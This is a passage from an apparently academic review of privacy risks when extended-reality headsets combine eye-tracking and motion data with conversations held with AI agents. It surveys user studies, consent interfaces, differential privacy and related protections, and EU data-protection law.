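The survey closest to the question is *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, which Bozkir and Kasneci published in December 2025. They recruited adults in Germany through an online panel and analysed 1,036 responses. Each person read about one imaginary pair of glasses, then rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

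The glasses came in twelve versions, which offered either mixed or virtual reality. Wearers either gave fixed voice commands or spoke freely to a generative AI chatbot. The software processed their speech on the glasses, on the wearer's own server or in the speech service provider's cloud.

None of these differences had a detectable effect on acceptance or concern. For example, worry about security and privacy averaged 3.64 when the glasses processed the speech and 3.76 when the cloud did. With groups of this size, the true difference could be between about −0.03 and 0.27, so there may be a small effect but not a large one. People might have reacted more strongly if they had compared two versions, because someone who reads only that a cloud service processes their speech may not think about the alternatives. Bozkir and Kasneci also suspect that some people who read about voice commands imagined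 a modern chatbot anyway.

The researchers' conclusion that people generally accept the technology is generous. Participants expected the glasses to be fun (about 4.0) and easy to use (3.8), but their intention to use them averaged 2.8, slightly below neutral. Participants' trust, which included confidence that the glasses would protect their anonymity, averaged 2.65.

Participants also ranked twelve kinds of data from most worrying (1) to least worrying (12). Random answers would give each kind an average rank of 6.5.

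| Kind of data | Average rank | Did people think the glasses could collect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 4.34 | Mostly yes |
| Video | 4.50 | Mostly yes |
| Audio | 4.94 | Mostly yes |
| Images | 5.35 | Mostly yes |
| Eye tracking | 5.67 | Mostly yes |
| Brain waves | 5.84 | Divided |
| Movements | 6.55 | Mostly yes |
| Text | 7.33 | Mostly yes |
| Heart rate | 7.86 | Divided |
| Reaction times | 7.94 | Mostly yes |
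| State of virtual objects | 8.63 | Mostly yes |
| Body temperature | 9.05 | Divided |

People probably worried less about eye tracking than about audio, although the paper describes concern about the two as comparable. About a thousand people ranked every item, so a gap of 0.73 is too large to be due to chance.

The low concern about text is odd, because a transcript contains most of what a wearer tells an agent. The questionnaire didn't define "text", so some people may have taken it to mean words on a virtual screen. Heart rate may rank low partly because many people doubted that the glasses could measure it, although they had similar doubts about brain waves and worried more about those.

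The ranking cannot show what people think of the combination. The introduction mentioned that the glasses could record both where the wearer looks and what they say, but no question covered what the two might reveal together. Someone who ranked eye tracking fifth and text eighth might be alarmed to learn that a company stores both kinds of data under one account, or might not care. Only 190 of the participants had ever owned a headset, so most were guessing how they would feel about owning one.

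In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could ask one group how worried they would be about a company that keeps transcripts, another about a company that keeps gaze data, and a third about a company that keeps both and can match them by time. If the third group was no more worried than the more worried of the other two, people would probably see no extra risk in the combination. The researchers could then ask participants what they think the company could learn from the data, since people can worry about a risk without understanding it.

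### Resignation and familiarity

Bozkir and Kasneci suggest several reasons why their three factors made no difference. Popular chatbots may have made people used to sending their words to a company's server. Participants may also have thought more about the chatbot than about the headset. Or people may be resigned to data collection and have stopped caring about its details because they feel unable to control it.

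People may have reacted much the same to their own server and a company's cloud because they were resigned, or because they didn't know the difference between the two. The survey did not measure either. An explanation could help people who don't know the difference, but people who are resigned need a choice that has a real effect.

The researchers recommend familiarizing people with these technologies through public education and training, and encouraging their use in daily life. They expect this to lead to "more informed acceptance". Their evidence is that people who used generative AI for more hours a day were more accepting of the imaginary glasses and trusted them more. However, people who already like AI probably use it more, so the result doesn't show that using AI makes people more accepting or trusting.

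People who had owned a headset, by contrast, were less inclined to use the imaginary glasses than people who had not. The researchers suggest that the novelty had worn off for this group or that they knew more about what headsets can do.

In Wang and colleagues' survey of camera glasses, wearers who were more familiar with the glasses worried less about privacy, but bystanders were about equally worried however familiar they were with the glasses. If familiarity reassured people by teaching them that the glasses were safe, it should probably have reassured bystanders too. Wearers may just get used to a device that is useful to them. Encouraging daily use could therefore raise acceptance without raising understanding. Bozkir and Kasneci's other recommendation, to describe the products clearly, addresses understanding more directly.

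### What people think their data reveals

Respondents to the survey for *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) were comfortable sharing gaze data for some purposes, such as detecting diseases early or controlling a device without their hands. Researchers later suspected that people seemed relaxed about eye tracking because they didn't know what it could reveal.

Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) therefore named the possible inferences in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*. They asked 1,015 people in the United States and Germany to imagine that a personal assistant app on augmented reality glasses or a phone could determine eleven traits, including depression, a heart condition and sexual preference. For most traits, comfort rarely reached neutral. People were more comfortable when the app used the inference to help them, and less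 comfortable when other people could see the data. As in the headset survey, it made little difference whether the data stayed on the device or went to the cloud.

The researchers conclude that people are generally concerned when they know what can be inferred. But everyone surveyed learned about the inferences, so the survey cannot show how much this knowledge changed their views. The questions also referred to data collected by the glasses or phone, not specifically to eye movements. Someone might object to an app detecting their depression whether it used their gaze or their messages. When asked which other capabilities of the glasses would make people uncomfortable, only about 2% of participants mentioned gaze.

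In *More Modalities, More Problems*, Radway, Soto and colleagues (2026) studied what people understood after using a real headset. They had 23 people try five apps on a Meta Quest 2 for three to five minutes each, without telling them the study was about privacy. Two of the apps requested microphone access and two used hand tracking. The researchers then asked participants what data each app had collected, how and why.

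Almost everyone mentioned tracking that responded to a deliberate action, such as punching in time to music, but only a few mentioned the tracking that continues in the background. People also recalled data better when it was central to the app. About half as many remembered the microphone request from YouTube as remembered the one from a virtual meeting. On YouTube, they had used the microphone for a single search. The headset tracks hands with outward-facing cameras, but some people had no idea how it did this, and one guessed echolocation.

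All the participants were under 30 and most were probably students, so older people may understand less. The Quest 2 has no eye tracking, and none of the apps was an AI agent. Still, the results suggest that combined data would be especially hard to notice. If people work out what an app collects from what it visibly does, they have little reason to suspect that it stores their glances next to their words. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people often assumed that headsets tracked only physical movement and overlooked inferences about their emotions and thoughts.

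### Permission for each sensor

A Quest app with microphone permission can use the microphone whenever the app is open. Every participant in the Quest study understood that the pop-up asked for access to the microphone, but many thought the app could listen only when they pressed a button. One estimated that YouTube could record for "at most 10 seconds".

The Quest 2 also gives wearers less control over some sensors than over others. Each app must ask for the microphone, but a single switch controls hand and body tracking for all apps. An app in use can follow the wearer's head without asking. Radway and colleagues found that Meta once required a pop-up for body tracking but later removed this requirement. Nearly all participants realized that the hand-tracking switch covered every app, because they had found it in the headset's main settings. About half saw this as convenient, and about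 half worried that it gave apps too much access.

A separate permission for every sensor in every app would give wearers more control, but it wouldn't address how the data is combined. Suppose a cooking app asks for the microphone so that the wearer can talk to its agent, and a week later asks for eye tracking so that the wearer can choose recipes by looking at them. Both requests are reasonable, but neither reveals that the developer can match the conversation to the gaze data and keep both. *Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* describes a similar problem with a single sensor, in which an app that needs motion data for a harmless purpose can also use it to infer something sensitive.

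Refusing one of the permissions helps. If the cooking app cannot access eye tracking, the developer has to estimate gaze from video or head movement, which is less accurate. But the wearer then loses the feature they wanted, and they will only think refusing is worthwhile if they know about the risk.

In their survey on eye tracking, Bozkir and colleagues recommend basing permissions on what an app may infer. A wearer could let an app use their gaze to log them in but not to infer their sexual preference. Such permissions are closer to what people care about but much harder to enforce, because an operating system can block a sensor but cannot check what a developer calculates from the data on a remote server. A privacy expert interviewed for a 2026 study of consent in virtual reality called permissions for individual sensors "the easiest to implement, but the hardest to understand".

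### Making people stop and think

In the same study, *Designing Privacy Interfaces for Informed Consent in Virtual Reality*, Paneva, Winterhalter and colleagues (2026) also tested a more engaging kind of permission. Eighteen people played a virtual escape game with six rooms, each of which needed a different kind of data. They set their permissions by putting green or red stickers in a virtual book, which also explained what each kind of data was for. An icon in the corner of their view showed when the game was collecting data. If they entered a room that needed data they had refused to share, a message invited them to change the setting or skip the room.

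Ten of the 18 participants refused at least one permission at first, most often for location or voice. When the game prompted them, two skipped a room rather than share their location, and the other eight changed their settings. Some of the eight may have changed their minds because they learned what the data was for, while others may just have wanted to finish the game. The game didn't collect any of the data. People may also be more careful at home, or less careful after seeing the same message many times.

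In *Embodied Consent Interfaces*, Paneva, Ma and Alt (2026) made giving permission more laborious. Twelve people used both ordinary "allow" or "deny" dialogs and a virtual kitchen in which each kind of data was a pizza ingredient. To share their voice or motion data, for example, they had to pick up the matching ingredient and put it on the pizza. They confirmed their choices by closing the oven and turning a knob.

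People granted 77.8% of permissions in the dialogs and 69.5% in the kitchen. With twelve people and six kinds of data, that is 56 of 72 permissions in the dialogs and 50 of 72 in the kitchen. Motion tracking accounted for four of the six-permission difference, as eleven people allowed it in the dialogs but only seven did in the kitchen.

The researchers describe this as more cautious behaviour, and one participant said that the pizza version made them more willing to read the explanations. But the kitchen also made refusing easier than allowing. People could refuse by leaving an ingredient where it was, while in the dialogs allowing and refusing each took one click. Another participant mentioned dropping ingredients by accident. The experiment didn't test whether people understood what motion data reveals, so it's unclear whether they refused out of caution or because allowing took more effort.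 Making refusal the easier option may still be a good idea, since it protects people who don't read the explanation.

### Alerts and dashboards

A headset could also warn the wearer when an app uses several sensors at once. For example, an icon with an eye and a speech bubble might show that an app was receiving gaze data and speech together. This would at least make the combination visible. Some players of the escape game liked having a constant reminder, and one said that because of the eye-tracking icon, the data collection "didn't get lost in the memory".

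An agent that answers questions about what the wearer sees would make such an icon appear almost constantly, so people might soon ignore it. The icon would also look the same whether an app used a glance to identify a tin of soup and then deleted it, or stored the glance for years. It wouldn't appear if a company collected speech in the morning and gaze data in the afternoon, then linked the two through the wearer's account. Radway and colleagues found that participants' recall depended more on what an app did than on its recording icon, although participants found icons useful for judging how long the microphone was on.

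A dashboard can show how data is stored and shared as well as what is happening now. A prototype by Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues rates each app red, yellow or green on ten subjects, including sensor access and the user's rights. Participants liked seeing the risks at a glance, though some found ten ratings overwhelming. Paneva and colleagues cite earlier research in which privacy dashboards mainly increased people's trust, with unclear benefits for their privacy.

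A dashboard that rates each kind of data separately could also give false reassurance. In the soup-tin example, neither the transcript nor the gaze log alone reveals which tin the wearer wants, so a dashboard might rate both records green. It would need an extra rating for whether the company can link the records.

### Asking an AI to explain the policy

Two studies presented in 2026 tested whether a language model can help by answering questions about privacy policies. In *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025), 22 people with varying knowledge of privacy used PRISMe, a browser extension that rates a website's policy on a dashboard and answers questions in a chat, so people can either skim or look for details. Participants used it in distinct ways. The researchers also reran the participants' questions with a version that retrieves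 relevant text before answering, to see whether this would fix some of the software's problems. In an earlier paper on the extension, *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025), participants valued its plain language, which particularly helped people who knew little about privacy.

The other study put an assistant inside virtual reality. Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues built an imitation app store for the Meta Quest 3 and had 21 people choose from three productivity apps in each of three sessions. They had no help in the first session. In the other two they had the dashboard and an assistant, which was a text chat in one and a talking avatar in the other. Both assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the text of each app's privacy policy.

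People asked an average of nine follow-up questions. Several said they usually accept tracking without reading about it but now paid more attention. Privacy rarely decided which app they chose, since price, usefulness and appearance mattered more, but some people rejected apps with poor ratings. Some found the avatar natural to talk to, while one "hated having someone stare at [them]". The chat was better for careful reading because people could go back over the answers, whereas the avatar spoke at most 25 words at a time.

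These results show that people will use a privacy assistant when researchers give them one, and that many feel better informed. The study did not test comprehension, so it cannot show whether people understood more. The session without help always came first, so people may have paid more attention to privacy later partly because they had worked out what the study was about. The researchers also did not check whether the assistant's answers were correct.

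Even a perfectly accurate assistant can only explain what is in the policy. The policies of Meta, Google and Apple neither expressly allow nor forbid joining conversations with gaze or motion data, so an assistant could only report that they don't address it. Some apps' policies are also incomplete. Paneva, Winterhalter and colleagues cite an analysis of network traffic in which virtual reality apps failed to properly disclose about 70% of their data flows. An assistant would need to monitor what the apps send to detect these improperly disclosed flows.

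### An assistant that also listens

A privacy assistant is itself a conversational agent, so it can collect the kind of data it is supposed to help protect. The prototype in the imitation app store used a Meta service to convert speech to text and sent the questions to GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers. A wearer who asked aloud, "Could this app work out that I have high blood pressure?" would therefore reveal their condition to both companies before installing the app. Wearers might disclose even more to an avatar if people do confide in lifelike characters, and the headset could record their gaze and movements as they talked.

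Freiberger and colleagues acknowledge that outside companies may process what people ask the assistant. A small model on the headset would keep the questions private, but they expect a larger commercial model to explain policies better. They tested only GPT-4o, so it is still unclear how much worse the small model would be.

Wearers could also ask questions that reveal less about themselves. The prototype suggests three questions about each rating, and choosing one reveals which app and subject the wearer is interested in but not their medical history. Suggested questions also help people who don't know what to ask. Most wearers might never think to ask whether the company can link conversations to sensor data, so that could be one of the suggestions.

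## Which technical protections still work when both kinds of data are present?

Wearers would not have to think of the right question if their headset itself limited what companies can link. Engineers have built many protections for sensor data, and some for conversations and camera images. None of the tests below involved an attacker who had both a transcript and sensor data, so we can only infer how well each protection would work against one.

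Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on protecting movement data in extended reality. Three of the papers change what the sensors can record, for instance with shoes that alter the wearer's walk. Another 27 alter the data before it reaches apps or other users, and 20 alter recordings that someone has already collected. Only the first approach protects wearers from the headset's maker, which has the original data under the other two.

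Forty-two of the papers in the review try to prevent identification, but only six try to hide health information. Twenty-six papers tested their protections only against attackers who did not know about them, although attackers who do know consistently succeed more often. Informed attackers can train a model on protected data or switch to an unprotected sensor. The review covers only movement, so it does not consider speech as another source they could use.

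### Noise with a mathematical limit

Suppose a company publishes the average time that 100 wearers spent looking at beer, then publishes it again after one of them leaves. Anyone who compares the two averages can work out how long that person looked. *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations* (Bozkir, Günlü and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with people's weights. Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding random noise to each published result.

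Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in one entry, and let M be the procedure that adds the noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one entry can affect the chance of any result. At ε = 0.1, a result can be at most 1.11 times as likely with one set of data as with another that differs only in that entry. The limit is 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 148 times at ε = 5, which gives hardly any protection.

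A smaller ε needs more noise. The standard method takes the largest change that one entry can make to the result and divides it by ε to get the typical size of the noise. If each of the 100 wearers looked at beer for up to 60 seconds, one person could change the average by about 0.6 seconds. The noise would then average 0.6 seconds at ε = 1 and 6 seconds at ε = 0.1.

Gaze readings are harder to protect because consecutive readings are nearly identical. If a wearer looks at a tin for two seconds, a tracker running at 30 Hz records almost the same direction 60 times. If software adds a separate random error of about 8 cm to each reading, averaging the 60 readings cuts the error to about 1 cm (8/√60), small enough to identify the tin.

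When software releases several noisy results about the same data, their ε values add up. A small ε for each reading therefore guarantees little privacy for the glance as a whole. Sixty readings at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 6, which means the noisy results can be up to e⁶, or about 400, times as likely for one glance as for another.

To reduce this problem, Bozkir and colleagues split eye-movement measurements into slow and fast components, much as an audio program splits sound into bass and treble. They add noise to the slowest components, discard the rest and convert the result back. The components are less correlated than the original measurements, so an attacker gains less by averaging. One version of the method also uses the differences between consecutive measurements, which are even less correlated. The researchers report that the method hid people's identities with little loss of accuracy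 in tasks such as recognizing what kind of document someone was reading. They also found a mistake in the proof for an earlier version, so anyone relying on that proof would have added the wrong amount of noise.

The method assumes that a trusted organisation collects the original data and adds noise before sharing it. This can protect people from the recipients but not from the organisation, which might also hold their conversations. To protect people from the organisation too, the headset has to add the noise before sending anything, which usually makes the data much less useful.

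Differential privacy limits how much the protected data can reveal, whatever else an attacker knows. In the earlier invented example, an independent look at a label raised the chance that a wearer had a certain condition from about 17% to 39%. If the headset had protected the whole gaze record at ε = 0.5, the look could have multiplied the odds by at most 1.65, raising the probability to about 26%. The added noise would not hide what the wearer had already said, and it would make the gaze data almost useless to an agent that needs to know which tin the wearer means.

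### Summaries instead of a stream

Many apps need only a result computed from gaze data, such as which button the wearer selected. A headset can compute that result itself and withhold the underlying gaze readings, which number 1,800 a minute. Aziz and Komogortsev suggest that platforms give apps these results instead of the readings, unless an app can show that it needs every reading. Apple's headset already does something similar.

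A summary of sensor data removes most of the fine timing that helps identify people, but it can keep the most sensitive part of the meaning. "Looked at the beer for three seconds" is harder to trace to a person than the original recording. But when combined with a transcript in which the wearer mentions being four weeks sober, it may reveal just as much about their health.

Another approach, k-anonymity, makes each person's record match those of at least k − 1 others. *Privacy-preserving Scanpath Comparison for Pervasive Eye Tracking* (2024) cites earlier work in which k-anonymity kept gaze data more useful for predicting where people look than differential privacy did. But what a wearer says in conversation could undo this protection. If ten people share a gaze record and only one of them tunes pianos, a remark about work is enough to single that person out.

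### Disguising how someone moves

The simplest way to disguise a wearer's body is to alter the headset's reported height and the distance between the hands. Software can also add noise to an avatar's movements or transfer them to a skeleton with different proportions. All of these changes can interfere with live use, because a wearer whose virtual hand is several centimetres from their real one may miss what they reach for. Researchers asked people to try only ten of the 30 protections for live use in the review by Ibragimov and colleagues.

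Hiding the body also leaves habits of movement, which supplied most of the information that identified the Beat Saber players.

### Protecting one sensor but not another

Aziz and Komogortsev tested what happens when a platform protects some sensors and leaves others unprotected. They used recordings of the same 38 people as in their comparison of single and combined sensors, taken over two sessions at 90 readings a second. They assumed the attacker was an app developer with ordinary access to the data, so encryption and firewalls would not help.

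The gaze protection replaced each reading with a weighted average of the 108 before it, which covers 1.2 seconds. Because this is smoothing rather than differential privacy, it has no privacy parameter ε. The head and hand protection used part of MetaGuard, an existing tool that hides height and arm span with differentially private noise, with ε set to 1 for the head and 0.5 for the hands. Both protections ran at the strongest settings their inventors recommended.

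The researchers then trained a separate identification model for each combination of protected and open data. They trained each model on data with the same protections as the test data, as a well-informed attacker would. The table shows how often each model identified the right person.

| Data the model received | No protection | All of it protected | Only gaze protected | Only head and hands protected |
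| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze | 62.5% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Head | 60.0% | 38.9% | – | – |
| Hands | 42.5% | 54.4% | – | – |
| Head and hands | 65.0% | 48.9% | – | – |
| Gaze and head | 62.5% | 32.8% | 70.0% | 57.2% |
| Gaze and hands | 57.5% | 43.1% | 45.0% | 73.1% |
| Gaze, head and hands | 75.0% | 40.8% | 72.5% | 48.9% |

Smoothing worked very well when the model had only gaze data, cutting identification accuracy from 62.5% to 10%. The paper puts chance at 2.6%, or one in 38, but each test involved only the nine or ten people the researchers had left out of training. If the model chose only among them, guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the model did no better than chance after smoothing.

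Smoothing gaze data stopped helping once the model also had unprotected data on head position. The model then identified 70% of people, compared with 62.5% when nothing was protected. That increase is well within the variation between test groups, so smoothing gaze probably made no difference. With all three sensors, protecting only gaze lowered the share of people identified from 75% to 72.5%.

Protecting head and hand data while leaving gaze unprotected seems to do better, at 48.9%, but this figure probably overstates how well the protection works. Nine of the model's eleven inputs were protected movement data, and the researchers suspect that this led the model to neglect the two gaze inputs. A real attacker could discard the protected data and use gaze alone, which scored 62.5%.

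Even with everything protected, the model identified 40.8% of people from all three sensors. The noise added to the hand data had no measurable effect, perhaps because it hides arm span but not how someone moves. These results come from one model, one protection for each kind of data and 38 people, and another combination could give quite different percentages. The main finding, that an attacker who can identify someone from unprotected data has no reason to attack the protected data, depends less on the exact percentages.

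A transcript could therefore defeat the same protections, though nobody has tested this. Neither smoothing nor MetaGuard changes what the wearer says, so if the wearer dictates their name, the attacker needs no sensor data to identify them. Less direct remarks would also help the attacker. Suppose a few remarks about work and family narrow a city down to ten people, and the attacker has earlier recordings of each. The 40.8% result suggests that an attacker using protected sensor data could still pick out the right person much more often than by guessing.

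Smoothing the gaze data would also do little to hide the wearer's interests. Averaging over 1.2 seconds blurs the quick eye movements that differ between people, but a three-second look at the beer would still be detectable. If the agent had just described the shelf, the transcript would show what the wearer was looking at.

### Taking personal details out of a prompt

*Adanonymizer* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) is an early privacy tool for conversations. A language model on the user's own computer replaces personal details in a prompt with invented ones before the prompt goes to a chatbot. The user balances privacy against the expected quality of the answer by dragging a point on a panel with one axis for each.

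To design the panel, the researchers asked 221 people to rate how risky it was to share 74 kinds of information and how much leaving each one out would harm the answers. The two ratings were not significantly correlated, so people can remove some sensitive details without harming the answers much. Health details are an exception, because people rated them less risky to share than identity details (4.94 against 5.45 out of 7) but more important for a good answer (4.61 against 4.31). A tool that follows these ratings would tend to remove the wearer's name but keep the fact that they have high blood pressure.

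In a trial with 36 people, users spent an average of 11.5 seconds correcting Adanonymizer's changes, compared with 31.7 seconds when the software chose the balance itself and 101.8 seconds with a method that swaps words under differential privacy. But they did not feel significantly better protected with Adanonymizer than with the alternatives, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could recover the missing details. An attacker might be able to, because Zaman and Garimella's model could often infer traits from messages that did not state them.

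Adanonymizer works only on text. On a headset, it could change "Ruth" to "Anna" in the prompt while location data showed where Ruth lives. The headset also has to turn speech into text before any tool can edit it. If the provider receives the audio, it already has the original words.

### Covering what the camera sees

Two systems from 2026 limit what a cloud model receives from a headset's camera. In *PRISM-XR*, Chen, Zhu and Li (2026) built an assistant that several people in one room can ask to create virtual objects or explain real ones. The headset listens for a wake word, then sends the request and a camera image to a computer in the same room. That computer transcribes the request and lists the objects in the image with their positions. The cloud model, GPT-4o, receives the transcript and the list but not the image.

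The list is often enough, but not if someone asks for the colour of a keyboard. GPT-4o then specifies which part of the image it needs. The local computer cuts out that part, shows it to the wearer, and uploads it only if they agree.

The researchers placed twelve kinds of object in a room, including medicine, identity cards and letters, and asked 28 people which they considered sensitive. At least one highly sensitive object appeared in 15 of the 28 original images (53.57%) and 2 of the 28 cropped ones (7.14%). The drop is large, but with so few images the exact rate is very uncertain. Cropping typically failed when objects overlapped, such as when a bank card lay on the book that someone had asked about. Wearers are supposed to catch these cases before giving their approval, but participants warned that people may confirm out of habit.

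An answer took 7.7 seconds on average, not counting the time to approve the image. The list of objects can also reveal private information. If the software learned to recognize boxes of tablets, it could send the cloud model a list showing that one was on the counter, even if it uploaded none of the image.

*VisGuardian* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) runs on augmented reality glasses and hides every private object it detects, instead of selecting what to send. The wearer can tap one object to hide or reveal a whole group, such as all screens or everything that belongs in a bedroom. In a trial with 24 people, choosing settings this way took 15.2 seconds, compared with 20.4 seconds using a slider and 18.3 seconds selecting objects one at a time. Only the difference from the slider was clearly more than chance.

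The software is fast, at 14 milliseconds per image, and used little extra battery, but its detection is weak. On test images it found only 54% of the private objects, and 67% of the objects it flagged were correct. (The abstract gives 0.67 as a broader accuracy score, but the detailed results put that score at 0.60.) Of the 24 participants, 23 chose to reveal sensitive objects that the agent had to see for a task.

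Neither system edits the wearer's words. If the wearer asks, "Can I eat grapefruit with these blood pressure tablets?", covering the tablet box in the camera image protects very little. Neither team tested whether someone could work out what was under a cover from the conversation, from earlier images or from where the wearer was looking. Covering parts of the image still protects people and papers that nobody mentions, which may be most of what is in a room.

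### Keeping the data on the device or sealing it in the cloud

If the headset does all the processing itself, it can combine gaze and speech data without sending either to anyone else. This would protect the wearer against app developers, model providers and anyone who steals data from a server, but not against a headset maker that later changes the software to upload the results.

The main drawback of running the model locally is less accurate answers. Chen and colleagues compared cloud models with two models small enough to run on their local computer, a workstation with four graphics cards. GPT-4o put 89% of requests in the right category, while the small models managed 31% and 23%. GPT-4o placed virtual objects correctly 97% of the time, and the small models did so 1% and 29% of the time. Those small models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones should do better, but a pair of glasses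 has much less computing power than that workstation.

Splitting the work between the headset and the cloud model may be more practical. The headset could use gaze to work out what "this" refers to, then send the model a question about low-salt tomato soup. The provider would not receive the gaze data or the image, but it would still learn which soup the wearer had asked about.

With sealed cloud hardware, a headset can use a large model without letting the model's operator read the data. The server's processor keeps the data encrypted in memory, so even an administrator can't read it. Before sending anything, the headset checks a signed statement of which program the server is running. If it matches a program that outsiders have inspected, the headset encrypts the data so that only that program can read it. The program then returns an answer and deletes the data.

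Sealing the program limits who can read the data, but the program can still draw inferences from it. It could combine gaze and speech to infer that the wearer is depressed, then send that inference to an advertiser, even if no employee ever read the data. Wearers would need inspectors to check what leaves the sealed program as well as what enters it. They would also have to trust the processor's maker, since a flaw in the processor could expose all the data inside the sealed program.

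### What a coordinated design would need

The study by Aziz and Komogortsev calls for protections that cover all of a headset's sensors together. When the wearer also talks to an AI agent, protections would also have to cover what the wearer says. The design below is a proposal that nobody has built or tested.

A protection for both kinds of data would start with one privacy budget, a limit on the total ε for everything the headset releases about a wearer. MetaGuard's settings of 1 for the head and 0.5 for the hands add up to 1.5, which raises the limit on the increase in an attacker's odds from 2.7 times to 4.5 times. Smoothed gaze and ordinary speech can't be included in this sum because they have no ε. The budget would therefore have to cover every release of sensor data, including any description of a glance that the headset puts into a prompt, and assume that the attacker already has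 the transcript.

Small privacy losses add up over repeated reports unless a privacy budget limits the total. Suppose the headset reports whether the wearer looked at the low-salt soup or the ordinary one, but randomly reverses enough reports for each to meet ε = 0.5. A single report is right 62% of the time. If the wearer always looks at the soup they prefer, the more common answer in 100 reports is right about 99% of the time. A budget would stop the reports long before then, but it would also stop any feature that relied on them.

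The conversation and the sensor data would also need separate identifiers, so that a company couldn't join them by looking up one account number. But the company could still match them by their exact start times. Rounding the times to the nearest hour helps only for the first few conversations. Suppose a service has a million wearers, and 10,000 of them, a different random group each time, use the agent in any given hour. One conversation then matches about 10,000 gaze logs. After three conversations in different hours, only about one other wearer is expected to match all three (1,000,000 × 0.01³ = 1), and after four there is probably none. The identifiers would therefore have to change often, perhaps with every session.

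Even without exact times, a gaze summary and a transcript could be matched by their contents, for example if both name the same rare brand of soup. Deleting both records quickly reduces the chance of finding such matches and leaves less data for training a model to recognize someone. Deletion would have to include summaries and prompts as well as raw data, and it would not remove what a company's models had already learned.

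These measures limit what outsiders can do, and what a company can do later with data it has stored. They do little against a company that controls the headset and wants to combine the data as it arrives. To prevent this, wearers would need a headset that cannot send both kinds of data, or a law that forbids the company to combine them.

### What an agent that uses gaze cannot give up

When a wearer looks at a tin and asks "Will this one do?", the agent has to match the word "this" to where the wearer was looking. The speech and gaze recordings must share a clock for a second or so, and whatever system answers the question must identify the tin the wearer meant. Adding too much noise to the gaze data would point to the wrong tin, and rounding the timestamps to the hour would make the question unanswerable.

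The agent needs little else. It can answer without the glance at the beer ten seconds earlier or the width of the pupils, and it doesn't need a copy of the gaze data after it has answered. A headset could keep only a few seconds of gaze data in memory and delete them after each question, with little loss for this purpose.

Some agents need far more data. The reading assistant that Danry and colleagues tested has to follow a reader's eyes through a whole text. *Can Large Language Models Be Good Companions?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes smart glasses that send what the wearer sees and hears to the cloud, where software turns it into a record of daily events and then into a profile of the wearer's personality, habits and preferences, which it revises over time. In laboratory tests, giving the agent this personal context raised its score for common ground with its users by 42%.

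A companion agent depends on the combined record of sensor data and conversation. Keeping the two under separate identifiers and deleting them quickly would remove the memory that makes the agent feel like a companion. Its makers could still protect the record by keeping it on the wearer's own hardware or on a sealed server that releases only the agent's replies. The wearer would then rely on the agent not to tell the wrong person what it had learned.

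## What does the law say about combining them?

Neither the European Union nor any US state appears to have a law specifically about combining a headset's sensor data with what its wearer tells an AI agent, but general privacy laws still apply. In the EU, those laws would rarely let a company infer an illness from the combined data without asking the wearer. Companies in most of the United States have more freedom to do so.

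Suppose a wearer tells the agent, "I've been sleeping badly for weeks." The company that runs the agent stores the transcript with gaze data from the headset and heart data from a paired watch. A model then estimates a 70% chance that the wearer is depressed, although they never mentioned their mood.

### Is the data personal, and is it sensitive?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. The transcript, gaze data and heart data all qualify if the company keeps them under the wearer's account. So does the estimate of depression, even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data.

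It is harder to say whether a gaze log without a name is personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that data labelled with a code instead of a name may be personal for the company that can match codes to names, but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A recipient that also has labelled recordings of the same people's movements would struggle to argue that it has no such means, since people can be identified by how they move.

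The GDPR also lists special categories of data, including health, religion and sexual orientation, which companies may process only under narrow exceptions. The remark about sleep may already count as health data. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court held that a web page mentioning a colleague's injured foot contained health data. Gaze data is less clearly covered, because the GDPR treats biometric data as a special category only when a company uses it to identify someone. Gaze data that only helps to guess a mood would have to qualify as health data instead.

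Lithuania required some officials to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that naming an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, so publishing the name counted as processing special category data. By the same reasoning, a gaze log could become health data when a company uses it to deduce an illness.

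The Court has since extended this approach in two ways that matter for headsets:

- **Uncertain inferences.** In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if the customer might be buying for someone else. The company could therefore not escape the rule because its model was only 70% sure.
- **Mixed records.** In a 2023 case against Meta, it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the restrictions apply to the whole set.

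Even earlier, in 2015, a joint working party of European regulators advised that raw sensor data is health data if a company can use it, alone or with other data, to draw a conclusion about someone's health. It added that such conclusions are health data whether or not they are accurate.

### Consent and purpose

The company would most likely need the wearer's explicit consent for the depression estimate. The GDPR has other exceptions, such as treatment by a health professional, but they would rarely apply to a consumer headset.

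The company must also respect the purpose for which it collected each kind of data. If the wearer mentioned their sleep to get advice, the company can use the remark to give that advice. Before reusing the remark for something else without consent, it must consider how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect the wearer. Screening the wearer for depression to sell advertising would almost certainly fail that test. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court held that Meta could not target advertising using all the personal data it had, without limiting how long it used the data or which types it used.

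The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied similar reasoning to voice assistants in 2021. It treated carrying out a request, improving the software, identifying the speaker and building an advertising profile as separate purposes, and permission for one doesn't automatically cover the others.

A company can still ask for consent. If a wearer taps "I agree" on a clear request to estimate their mental health from their speech, gaze and heart rate, that could make the whole process lawful, provided they had a real choice.

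### A rule about joining data

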